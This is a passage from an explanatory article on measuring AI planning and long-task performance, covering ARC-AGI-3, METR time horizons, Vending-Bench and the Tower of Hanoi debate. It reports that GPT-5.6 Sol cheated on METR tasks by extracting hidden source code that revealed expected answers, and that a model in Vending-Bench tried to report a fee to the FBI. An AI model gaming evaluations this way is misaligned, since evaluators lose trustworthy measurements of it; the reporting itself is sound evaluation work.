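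Liew's scores contain another error. He reports 21% for an agent that won four of the 25 games. Under ARC Prize's rules, no game can score more than 100%, so four wins can contribute at most 16% to the overall score.

The official results do not depend on the public games, which Liew claims are easy. *ARC-AGI-3* excludes scores on the public games from the official leaderboard, and ARC Prize has released a program that scores 100% on those games by replaying human solutions. Liew also regards the private games as the real test. He reports that a search program scored 0.30 on them, but he says in one place that this score covers all 55 games and in another that it may cover only some.

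### The 2026 competition and later benchmarks

ARC Prize 2026 offers $2 million in prizes across ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3. Entrants must publish their code. Their programs run without internet access, so entrants can't use models such as Astra. ARC Prize awarded the first ARC-AGI-3 milestone prize for entries submitted by June 30, and a second milestone period ran until September 30.

The June winner, The Duck, came from Tufa Labs, the team behind StochasticGoose. It uses a 27-billion-parameter open model from Alibaba, which plays by writing and running short Python programs. The team found that the model played worse with their hand-designed tools than when it improvised. The second-place entry, Reki, shows pictures of the game to a Google model, which describes what has changed and chooses the next one to four actions. The model may still plan further ahead than that, but Reki's success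 suggests that frequent checking can make up for some lack of foresight in these games.

When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it was already working on a fourth version and planning a fifth, according to TBPN Digest's broadcast summary *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3* (2026). It hoped to release a new version each year but had not committed to dates. After Astra's results in September, ARC Prize said it was considering how to test whether AI systems can improve themselves and produce open-ended innovations. Such work would have no fixed end point at which to count moves, as a game level does.

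## The case for measuring the length of tasks instead

Blocksworld problems and ARC-AGI-3 games take a person minutes. Someone deciding whether to give an AI system a week's work may learn more by giving it longer and longer jobs and noting the length at which it begins to fail. METR has measured AI systems this way since March 2025. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) justifies this method on the grounds that AI agents, models that act through tools such as a command line, struggle more with stringing actions together than with single steps. A puzzle that isolates one skill might not reveal this weakness.

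Task length also puts very different systems on one scale. A typical benchmark is useful for a couple of years, until the best models solve nearly all of it. The time people take to complete a task ranges from seconds to months, so the same scale can measure both GPT-2, a 2019 model that could manage two-second tasks, and models released seven years later.

### Timing people, then testing models

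For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The tasks range from trivial ones to ones that would take a professional more than a day.

| Time a skilled person needs | Task |
| --- | --- |
| 3 seconds | Pick out the shell script from four file names |
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
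| 9 minutes | Fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Work out from examples how to convert data between two formats, and write a script to do it |
| 8 hours | Make a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times faster |

METR paid professionals with about five years' experience on average to do the tasks, and timed them. They were new to each project. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person finishes in one hour and another in four, the task's length is two hours. METR had no human times for 21 tasks and used researchers' estimates instead.

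Each model then attempted each task about eight times, and a program marked every attempt as a success or a failure. METR fits a curve to these results, separately for each model:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is how long the task takes a human. The fitting procedure chooses h and β to make the observed results as likely as possible. When t equals h, the formula gives a 50% chance of success, so h is the model's *50% time horizon*. β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

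Suppose a model succeeds in 80% of its attempts at 30-minute tasks and 20% of its attempts at eight-hour tasks. METR uses the logarithm of human time, so the halfway point between these lengths is two hours, which is four times 30 minutes and a quarter of eight hours. The curve through both points has h = 2 hours and β = 1, so the 50% time horizon is two hours. The 80% time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time, is h × (1/4)^(1/β), or 30 minutes. With the same h and a shallower curve, where β = 0.5, it would be seven and a half minutes.

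A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, not how long the model can work unattended. The model usually finishes such tasks much faster than a person would. Its chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks. According to METR's web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks close to its horizon, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

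### From 3.5 minutes to the end of the scale

In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR (2026) enlarged the set to 228 tasks and measured 14 models again. The first four rows below come from that release.

| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
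| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 hours | Not given here |

The January figures for recent models are probably somewhat high. In March, METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake that it estimates had raised them by up to 20% of the horizon. The figure for Opus 4.6 includes the correction, and Lee (2026) reports the interval for that figure in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. When METR added Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

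Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. On the enlarged set, METR found a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. Part of this acceleration came from the change of tasks, since the doubling time for models released since 2024 was 109 days on the old set. Switching to the new tasks also raised the estimate of GPT-5's horizon by 55% and lowered the estimate of GPT-4's by 35%.

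METR's June 2026 estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon depends on how METR scores cheating. METR (2026) reported that the model cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR usually counts attempts that involve cheating as failures, which gives a horizon of about 11.3 hours. Discarding those attempts gives 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, and counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. METR considers none of the three estimates robust.

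Later evaluations rely less on a single number. In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five selected tasks, including a contest to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget. Five tasks are too few to fit a useful curve. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented METR's latest evidence on public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They said in the full title that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

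### Why a horizon of twelve hours is a rough figure

To locate the 50% point, METR needs tasks that a model can do and tasks that it can't. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so few were left to show where its ability ends. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take eight hours or more. METR had timed people on just five of those, and the lengths of the other 26 are estimates. An earlier critique, *how to game the metr plot*, similarly objected that the range from one to four hours, which decided the results for much of 2025, contained only 14 tasks.

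In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, METR (2026) tested other reasonable modelling choices, some of which had large effects. Oddly, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon would have fallen from 12 hours to 9 if it had solved every task shorter than 15 minutes. This is because its occasional failures on very easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, and a shallower curve crosses 50% later. Leaving out tasks with public solutions would reduce its horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because it scored highly on a few machine-learning problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those problems.

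The human times are noisy as well. METR estimates that 80% of single timed attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' guesses within a factor of four. Some of the tasks listed as longest probably seem so long because the person timed was slow or a researcher guessed too high, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. METR's rough correction would lower those horizons by about 30%, though METR can't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

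These problems affect the trend much less. If the tasks at some length happen to be easy, every model's horizon goes up together and the growth rate barely changes. An error of a factor of two also matters little in a series that has grown from seconds to hours. The measure is therefore good evidence that models can complete much longer software tasks than they could in 2023, but poor evidence about which of two recent models is ahead. In a METR (2026) note on the measure's limits, one of the measure's main designers said he had no idea whether Opus 4.5's true horizon was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

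### A long task may need only a short plan

METR does not count a batch of short, independent tasks as one long task. It treats solving a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could share the work. Its typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

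But steps can depend on one another without requiring anyone to plan far ahead. A programmer can work for eight hours by fixing one fault, running the program and fixing whatever breaks next, and never think more than ten minutes ahead. She needs a good memory, patience and the sense to drop an idea that isn't working. The five-block deadlock described earlier takes a person moments to solve, yet the right first move depends on later moves. The time a task takes a person measures how much work it contains, but a planning test should measure how far ahead the worker has to look.

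The length of a task also depends on who does it. Kwa and colleagues gave outside contractors real repairs to make to METR's own software, and they took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. Both groups had to make much the same repairs, so the contractors presumably spent most of the extra time learning how the code worked. AI agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, and worse than the maintainers' times would predict. A long time horizon may therefore be due in large part to reading unfamiliar code quickly.

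Horizons also vary with abilities unrelated to foresight. METR found that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to operate a computer by looking at the screen, partly because of models' poor vision. It estimates Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in a real kitchen at about two minutes.

Kwa and colleagues examined the records of 63 failed attempts, 31 by GPT-4 and 32 by o1. They attributed four of GPT-4's failures and six of o1's to poor planning or a poor choice of tool. GPT-4 most often failed by repeating an action that had already failed, which explained 12 of its failures but only two of o1's. Half of o1's failures came from giving up too early. The two sets aren't directly comparable because o1 was failing at harder tasks, and a model may give up because it has no plan. But the records suggest that much of the early growth in horizons came from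 models getting better at noticing mistakes and trying something else.

METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph* that a program can grade them all, that they involve no other people or agents, and that mistakes seldom have serious consequences. METR had already acknowledged all of this. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that agents had a 46% success rate on the company's own two-to-four-hour research tasks in October 2026, and Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's chart greatly overstates what agents can do on real research.

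### A half-life for AI agents

If a system can do a day's work, why can't it do two days' work by doing one day's work twice? Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple answer. Suppose an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of human working time. If it gets through Monday's work half the time, it gets through Monday's and Tuesday's a quarter of the time. Success then decays like a radioactive substance:

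chance of success = (1/2)^(t/h)

The 50% time horizon h is the half-life, as one would expect if a long task were a chain of subtasks and failing any of them meant failing the whole task.

The model has only one adjustable number, so it makes a definite prediction about reliability. The length at which an agent succeeds with probability p is h × ln(p)/ln(0.5). For 80% this comes to 0.32 of the 50% horizon, and for 99% to about a seventieth. With a two-hour horizon, it compares with the curve from the earlier example as follows:

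| Task length | METR's curve, β = 1 | Constant failure rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 minutes | 80% | 84% |
| 1 hour | 67% | 71% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 33% | 25% |
| 8 hours | 20% | 6% |

If Ord's model were right, horizons could grow without any improvement in planning. An agent that made fatal mistakes half as often per hour would have twice the horizon, even if it planned no further ahead.

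The prediction looked good for the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. It fitted Claude Opus 4.5 much worse. On the old task set, that model's 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives its 80% horizon as 27 minutes, a ratio of 0.09. A constant failure rate would have put the 80% horizon at about 93 minutes.

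The mismatch is a less serious problem than it looks, because METR reads both horizons off the same curve. METR notes that a model that improves on the longest tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon. Solving a few more very long tasks makes the curve shallower, so it drops below 80% at a shorter task length.

There was broader evidence against the model, though. Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's results with a more flexible curve, called a Weibull curve:

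chance of success = exp(−(t/λ)^k)

λ sets the time scale, and k sets how the failure rate changes. If k is 1, the rate is constant and the curve is the same as Ord's. If k is below 1, the failure rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, mostly near 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, published in February 2026, Ord accepted this and withdrew the constant rate. A k of 0.6 would make the 80% horizon about 0.15 of the 50% horizon, which is closer to the figure for Opus 4.5 but still above it. Ord had expected Opus 4.5 to have a lower k, more like a person's, and was puzzled that it didn't.

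Ord had already noted in 2025 that a mixture of easy and hard tasks could produce the same pattern, even if an agent does not become safer as it gets further into a task and understands the problem better. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of one hour and the other half have a half-life of 16 hours. The agent's failure rate never changes within any task, yet its overall success rate drops by 27% over the first hour of task length and by only 7% between four hours and five. By four hours it is failing nearly all the hard tasks, so most of its successes are on the easy ones, where an extra hour lowers the success rate only slightly.

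*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that METR's curve alone isn't enough to distinguish these explanations, however many tasks it is based on. Repeated attempts at the same task can help. If the failure rate is constant within each task, two successes in a row on a one-hour task should be as likely as one success on a two-hour task, even when some tasks are harder than others. In METR's original data, the five leading models succeeded twice in a row on a task more often than they succeeded once on a task twice as long. Taken at face value, this means failure becomes *more* likely as a task goes on, the opposite of the usual reading of Hamilton's result. On the newer data, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times.

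Zhao's test assumes, among other things, that longer tasks are no harder per hour than shorter ones. Zhao also offers the simpler explanation that the time a task takes a human is only a loose guide to how hard it is for an AI. Another finding he cites fits this explanation well. For 83% of model-task pairs, the attempts either all succeeded or all failed, compared with the roughly 60% expected if attempts were independent. Success seems to depend heavily on which task a model gets, and less on how many hours it has in which to make a mistake. Settling the question will require giving agents the same task at several lengths.

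### Running a shop and crossing a network

METR's tasks end when the agent submits its work. Other tests have a system act for a long time in a simulated world that responds to its actions.

In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Backlund and Petersson of Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, put a model in charge of a simulated vending machine. The model starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee. It has to find suppliers, order stock by email, set prices, refill the machine and collect the cash. A run lasts up to 2,000 messages and ends early if the model can't pay the fee for ten days in a row. None of these jobs is hard, so the benchmark mainly tests whether the model can keep doing them sensibly for simulated months.

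Early models often couldn't run the simulated business reliably. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of about $2,218 over five runs, compared with $844 for the one person who tried. In its worst run, however, it finished with $476. In one run it tried to stock goods that had not arrived, concluded that the business had failed, and tried to report the daily fee to the FBI as a crime. Backlund and Petersson found little connection between when these breakdowns happened and when the model's context filled up, so lost memory is not an obvious explanation.

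The second version of the test runs for a simulated year. When Andon Labs released it in November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro did best, with an average final balance of about $5,478. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about $8,018 the following February. Both balances are far below the roughly $63,000 that Andon Labs thinks a good strategy could earn. The balance depends on bargaining and pricing as well as foresight, and a model could do quite well by checking the stock each day and reordering in time for the next delivery.

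The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests advanced AI systems on a simulated company network where a complete attack takes 32 steps. The score is the number of steps completed, so attempts earn partial credit, unlike under METR's pass-or-fail marking. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026) reports that with the same token limit, GPT-4o completed 1.7 steps on average and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8. In April 2026, with a limit ten times higher, Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and completed all 32 in three of ten attempts.

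The higher limit alone accounts for some of that improvement, since Opus 4.6 averaged about 16 steps with it. An agent that can make more attempts at each obstacle will get further along the chain whether or not it planned the route. The simulated network also has no defenders, so the agent never has to change its plan in response to an opponent.

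## Whether failure on a long problem is a failure to plan

On most of the tests described so far, AI systems do worse as problems get longer. Longer problems may be harder to plan, but they also give a system more chances to make a mistake while carrying out a good plan. A June 2025 study by Apple researchers started the main argument about which of these explains the failures.

### Four puzzles and a collapse

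Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, chose four puzzles that they could enlarge without changing the basic rules:

| Puzzle | Task | Moves in the shortest solution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of n disks to another peg | 2^n − 1 |
| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers in a row with one empty cell | (n + 1)² − 1 |
| River Crossing | Ferry n actors and their n agents across a river | 11 for three pairs |
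| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of blocks | Roughly proportional to the number of blocks |

"The Illusion of Thinking" compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models with and without reasoning, and also tested OpenAI's o3-mini. Each model had 25 attempts at each puzzle size. A simulator checked every move, and a single illegal move made the whole answer wrong.

On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models did about as well as the reasoning models or better. Reasoning helped at medium sizes, but above a certain size every model failed almost every time. In Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models began to collapse at seven or eight disks. They also wrote less reasoning as the puzzles neared the size at which they failed, although they had most of their token allowance left. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that these models had not developed a general ability to solve planning problems.

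### Long solutions that need little planning

In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves one disk at a time between three pegs and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. To move ten disks to the third peg, the player moves the top nine to the middle peg, moves the largest disk to the third peg, and then moves the nine on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so three disks take 7 moves, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023.

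Adding disks to the Tower of Hanoi doesn't make the moves harder to choose, because a player who knows the following rule never has to look ahead. On odd-numbered moves, the player shifts the smallest disk to the next peg in a fixed direction. On even-numbered moves, the player makes the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk where it is.

Such a player can still make slips. Suppose a model makes each move correctly with probability p, its errors are independent, and it never corrects one. Its chance of making n correct moves in a row is p^n. To find the length at which success falls to one half, set p^n = 0.5 and take logarithms:

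n = ln 0.5 ÷ ln p

This gives about 69 moves at 99% accuracy per move and 693 at 99.9%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this formula to show how a small gain in accuracy per step can greatly extend the tasks a model can finish. It is the same as Ord's constant failure rate, but counts steps instead of time. For Tower of Hanoi, it gives these chances of success:

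| Disks | Moves | 99% accuracy per move | 99.9% accuracy per move |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |

A model that knew the rule but made one mistake every hundred moves would collapse at about the size where the models Apple tested did. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles, which corresponds to 99.3% accuracy per move. At that accuracy it would solve only about 3% of nine-disk puzzles, and its score did collapse at nine. But a model that lost track of the method at nine disks would get much the same score, so the scores aren't enough to tell which happened.

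One of Apple's results doesn't fit a constant error rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with ten disks, but made its first mistake before move 50 with twelve. The first 1,023 moves of the shortest twelve-disk solution are the same as the ten-disk solution, so the early moves were no harder. Either the earlier mistake was chance, or the size of the puzzle changed how the model approached it.

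### Did the models run out of room?

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, argued that the models stopped because of limits on answer length. Some models wrote that they would not list every move, to avoid making the answer too long.

The actual token limits can't explain most of the failures. At Lawsen's estimate of ten tokens per move, an eight-disk solution takes about 2,550 tokens, and a 64,000-token limit would be enough for twelve disks. Lawsen concedes that the collapse came well below twelve disks, and suggests that models estimate inaccurately how much they can write. But a model that had merely stopped early would have left a correct but unfinished list of moves, and Shojaee and colleagues found that the first wrong move in an eight-disk answer usually came around move 40 or 50.

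Shorter answers didn't solve the problem either. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time and gave it the current position before each new request. It still failed consistently with about eight disks or more. When two copies of the model took turns, they began to struggle at four disks, and they often made legal moves back and forth without getting closer to the goal. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) reports that models solving the puzzle in one pass never reached their 30,000-token limit.

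### The impossible river crossings

Lawsen's second objection, that the original study had counted failures on unsolvable River Crossing puzzles against the models, was correct. In River Crossing, no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. With a boat that holds three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more actor-agent pairs. Shojaee and colleagues later limited the test to fewer than six pairs. They replied that their main finding stood because most models had already failed at three pairs, which takes only 11 crossings.

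Dellibarda Varela and colleagues then tested Gemini 2.5 Pro only on solvable versions of the puzzle. It had little trouble with three pairs and a two-person boat, where Apple's models had failed. It also reliably solved a version with 100 pairs and a four-person boat, which takes about 200 crossings.

Solving the larger puzzle is less impressive than it sounds, because a simple routine is enough. In a boat that holds four, two pairs cross together, one pair brings the boat back, and the cycle repeats. Every actor stays with their own agent, so this never breaks the rule, and it moves 100 pairs in 197 crossings. Gemini did worst with four or five pairs and a three-person boat, where this routine is impossible and few sequences of crossings work. Those puzzles are much shorter but require more looking ahead, so failing them is better evidence of a planning problem than failing ten-disk Hanoi.

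### Writing a program instead of a list

Lawsen also asked several models to write a program that would print the 32,767-move solution for 15 disks, instead of listing every move. He reports that they did this with very high accuracy in fewer than 5,000 tokens, though he ran too few trials to give a precise accuracy figure.

Such a program determines every move in advance, so it counts as a plan. A model that can write one has a method for solving the puzzle, so something else must explain its failure to list the moves. But Shojaee and colleagues point out that programs for these puzzles probably appear in the models' training data. The result is therefore good evidence that the models knew a method for Tower of Hanoi, but weak evidence that they could have found one themselves.

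### When the model already has the method

Shojaee and colleagues also tested models on Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping with a solution algorithm in the prompt, so that the model supposedly only had to follow it. The models did no better, and their accuracy collapsed at about the same puzzle sizes.

This is probably the study's most informative result on Tower of Hanoi. If the models had been failing because they couldn't find a method, supplying one should have helped. The result shows a real weakness, but it seems to be in following a procedure rather than finding one.

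The Checker Jumping result is harder to interpret because the algorithm in that prompt is a search procedure: try each possible move, continue from there, and go back at a dead end. The model still had to do the whole search to find which moves to make, so this test didn't separate finding a plan from carrying it out.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, gave models a more direct rule for a ten-disk Hanoi puzzle. The position of the rightmost 1 in the binary move number shows which disk to move. For example, move 12 is 1100, whose rightmost 1 is third from the right, so the third-smallest disk moves. They also shuffled the disks' labels so that a memorised solution would not work. Accuracy still collapsed as they asked for more moves.

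They attribute this to small errors in attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier parts of its text. In their account, the errors build up until one pushes the model to a wrong token. They found that a constant, independent error rate fitted their data poorly. In one simple case of their own formula, the chance of success is

1 − 2^(−(h/c)²)

where c is the length of the task and h is the length at which the model succeeds half the time. The two accounts predict differently shaped declines:

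| Length of task | Constant error rate | Accumulating errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One quarter of h | 84% | Over 99.9% |
| Half of h | 71% | 94% |
| h | 50% | 50% |
| Twice h | 25% | 16% |
| Four times h | 6% | 4% |

The second pattern, near-perfect scores followed by a steep drop, can look like a sudden loss of reasoning ability even though the method hasn't changed. The full formula fitted most of the results across eight tasks, but it failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition. The good fit shows that a sharp collapse needn't mean a failure to plan, but it doesn't prove that attention errors are the cause, since the formula's two adjustable values could match many smooth declines.

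### The wrong move or the wrong position

Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, gave OpenAI's o4-mini a full strategy for Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, and asked for one move and the resulting position at a time. In Checker Jumping, it usually chose the right move but recorded the new position incorrectly. In a typical error, it left one red checker out of a long row of them. In Tower of Hanoi, it more often chose the wrong move, despite having the strategy.

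Errors in Checker Jumping were concentrated in a few positions. With 15 checkers of each colour, GPT-5.2 got the hardest step right only half the time when it started at that step, but every time when it started two steps earlier. The strategy and the correct move were the same in both cases, so difficulty in finding a plan can't explain the difference.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that splits Tower of Hanoi into single steps and corrects errors by taking a vote among several answers at each step. It completed the 20-disk puzzle, which takes more than a million moves, without an error. A model working without such help would have to average no more than about one error per 1.5 million moves to have an even chance of an error-free run.

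Voting works when errors are scattered, because different attempts seldom go wrong in the same way, but it fails when a model keeps making the same mistake. On the Checker Jumping puzzle with 15 checkers of each colour, GPT-5.2 never succeeded with voting alone. When the model's answers disagree, Pushkin and Abbé's method also has it write out the next eight steps from nearby positions. With this addition, GPT-5.2 succeeded every time.

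GPT-5.2 was the newest model in these puzzle studies, and Pushkin and Abbé ran it at a low reasoning setting. The problem sizes at which these models failed are therefore weak evidence about the best models of late 2026. Corrêa and colleagues found that even GPT-5 wrote a valid competition plan of 1,729 steps, so a collapse at around 200 moves is not a general limit on language models.

### Measuring execution alone

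Sinha and colleagues designed a task that requires almost no planning. The prompt contains a dictionary that pairs common words with numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn, the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. If the total is 20 and the next word is "river", which has the value −6, the correct answer is 14. Because the model is given both the plan (the words) and the knowledge it needs (the dictionary), a wrong total is a failure of execution.

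All but the smallest of the models that answered without reasoning nearly always got the first step right. But even the best of the Qwen and Gemma models in this test, with 32 billion parameters, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. Larger models lasted longer, although the task required no extra knowledge or foresight.

Accuracy on each turn also fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns so that a chosen share of the answers were wrong. They measured whether the model made the next addition correctly, starting from the total in the record. With a fully correct record, the largest ordinary models were still nearly perfect at turn 100. Models made more mistakes when the record contained more wrong answers, and using a larger model didn't remove the effect.

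Sinha and colleagues suggest that a model trained to continue text will tend to continue a record full of mistakes with more of them. Reasoning largely removed the problem. At turn 100, the Qwen reasoning models were about as accurate when all the earlier answers were wrong as when they were all right. This may be because their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. Deleting the earlier turns also helped the ordinary models, but telling them to check their work didn't fully solve the problem.

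This effect matters most on tasks where an early mistake can be corrected. Under Apple's marking, one wrong move meant failure, so later mistakes did not affect the score.

Reasoning also greatly increased how many additions a model could do in a single answer. Without it, even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 could not handle more than about six. These are the longest lists that reasoning models added up with at least 80% accuracy:

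| Model | Steps in one answer |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

If errors were independent, GPT-5's result would require about 99.99% accuracy per step. The task is easier than most long work because the numbers can be added in any order, and Sinha and colleagues accept that doing well on it is not enough for real projects. But if reasoning can improve execution this much, a model that gains reasoning could score higher on other long problems without planning any better.

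### Failures that do look like failures to plan

Errors in execution can't explain every failure. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) examines agents in environments with fixed, predictable rules. Agents that judged one step at a time made early choices that looked good at first but caused trouble later, and they rarely recovered. Agents that compared possible futures before acting stayed on a correct path for longer and recovered more often. Poor foresight is the natural explanation for the difference, though the extra computation used to compare futures may also have helped.

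The balance between planning failures and execution failures also depends on the task. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) compares a standard way of carrying out a model's plan with software tailored to the type of plan. The tailored software raised success on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, from 48% to 92%, but on real software repairs only from 36% to 44%. Poor execution seems to have been the main obstacle in the household tasks, while most of the failures on software repairs remained.

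### Testing one ability at a time

Researchers can sort failures by reading records of the attempts. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026), for example, separates faulty parts of a plan from wrong actions taken under a sound plan. But a wrong action can look the same whether the plan was faulty or sound, and one early error can cause many later ones. An experiment that changed one source of difficulty at a time would give clearer evidence.

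Blocksworld would suit such an experiment, because a program can check every move and calculate the shortest plan for problems of moderate size. The experiment would have three parts:

| Ability | What the model does | What changes | What stays the same |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finding a plan | Chooses the moves while a program keeps track of the blocks | The number of deadlocks | The length of the shortest plan |
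| Carrying it out | Receives the full list of moves and reports the arrangement after each one | The number of moves | The number of blocks |
| Recovering | Continues a half-finished plan after the researcher has misplaced a block | How much the misplaced block disrupts the plan | The length of the original plan |

In the first part, the model would have to finish in the fewest possible moves, because otherwise it could move every block to the table and rebuild. One 40-move problem might have 40 misplaced blocks and no deadlocks. Another might have 35 misplaced blocks, five of which have to go to the table before they can reach their final positions. If the model did much worse on the second problem, plan length could not be the reason.

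In the second part, the model would have no choices to make, so a falling score would show that it was losing track of a changing state. Tower of Hanoi could be a further check, because adding disks makes the solution longer without making the moves harder to choose.

The third part needs a comparison, because a model might fail after a mistake simply because the new position is hard to solve. The researcher should also give the model that position as a fresh problem. If it solves the fresh version more often, it has trouble noticing the mistake or giving up its original plan. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that agents completed more long tasks when they could return to a saved earlier state with information from their previous attempt. This suggests that recovery is a weakness, but returning to a saved state also gives the agent another try. The experiment would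 need to allow the same number of attempts to agents that can return to a saved state and agents that can't.

Finally, the model should solve some problems on its own. If it finds a correct plan 90% of the time and carries out a supplied plan 80% of the time, it should succeed about 72% of the time when it must do both, assuming the two kinds of failure are independent and it never recovers from a mistake. A higher score would suggest that it corrects some of its errors. A much lower score would suggest that planning and keeping track of the blocks interfere with each other, which neither of the separate tests would show.

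## Whether the score belongs to the model or to its memory and tools

A model can also fail a long task because the software around it discards its plan. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness and 99.9% with another. Some researchers think the lower score is the fair measure of the model, while others think it mainly shows what happens when a model loses its memory after every move.

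### What survives from one move to the next

A language model has no memory of its own between requests, so each time the harness requests a move, it has to send all the information the model will have about the game so far. A reasoning model produces private reasoning and then a visible reply, and the harness may keep both, one or neither.

ARC Prize's official harness discarded the model's private reasoning but carried its visible reply forward. The prompt printed in *ARC-AGI-3* describes this, so a model can preserve a plan by writing it in its reply.

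Suppose a model playing ls20 works out a 12-move route that passes a refill, changes the key and ends at the door. The harness executes one move per reply. If the reply contains only "up", the model's next request contains the new picture and a record of the move, but not the route. The model has to work out the route again, and it may settle on a different one. If it had a 95% chance of recovering the original route at each move, it would have about a 57% chance of staying on that route for all 11 remaining moves.

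According to OpenAI, the official harness also deleted the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. One picture of the game takes 4,096 characters, so the record could hold at most about 42 pictures. A long level can take an AI far more than 42 moves, so the AI could lose the evidence it had used to learn the rules while still playing that level.

### OpenAI's two settings

ARC Prize first looked for the cause of low scores in how the models played. For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, its staff reviewed 160 replays and reasoning traces from two models that had scored 0.43% and 0.18%. OpenAI's staff then examined GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts in the same way. They also found that the model thought at length about each move and made little progress, but they traced much of its confusion to the harness. Reading a model's reasoning may not reveal this kind of cause,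 because a model that has lost its notes can look much like one that never understood the game.

On July 29, 2026, OpenAI reported testing two settings it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning from move to move, and the other compacts old messages instead of deleting them.

| Games | Harness | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Semi-private | Official | 7.8% |
| Public | Official | 13.3% |
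| Public | Retained reasoning and compaction | 38.3% |

The settings nearly tripled the score on the same games, with about a sixth as many output tokens. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares the 38.3% with Sol's 7.8% and Claude Opus 5's 30.2%, but those two scores come from the semi-private games, so the result doesn't show that Sol had overtaken Opus 5.

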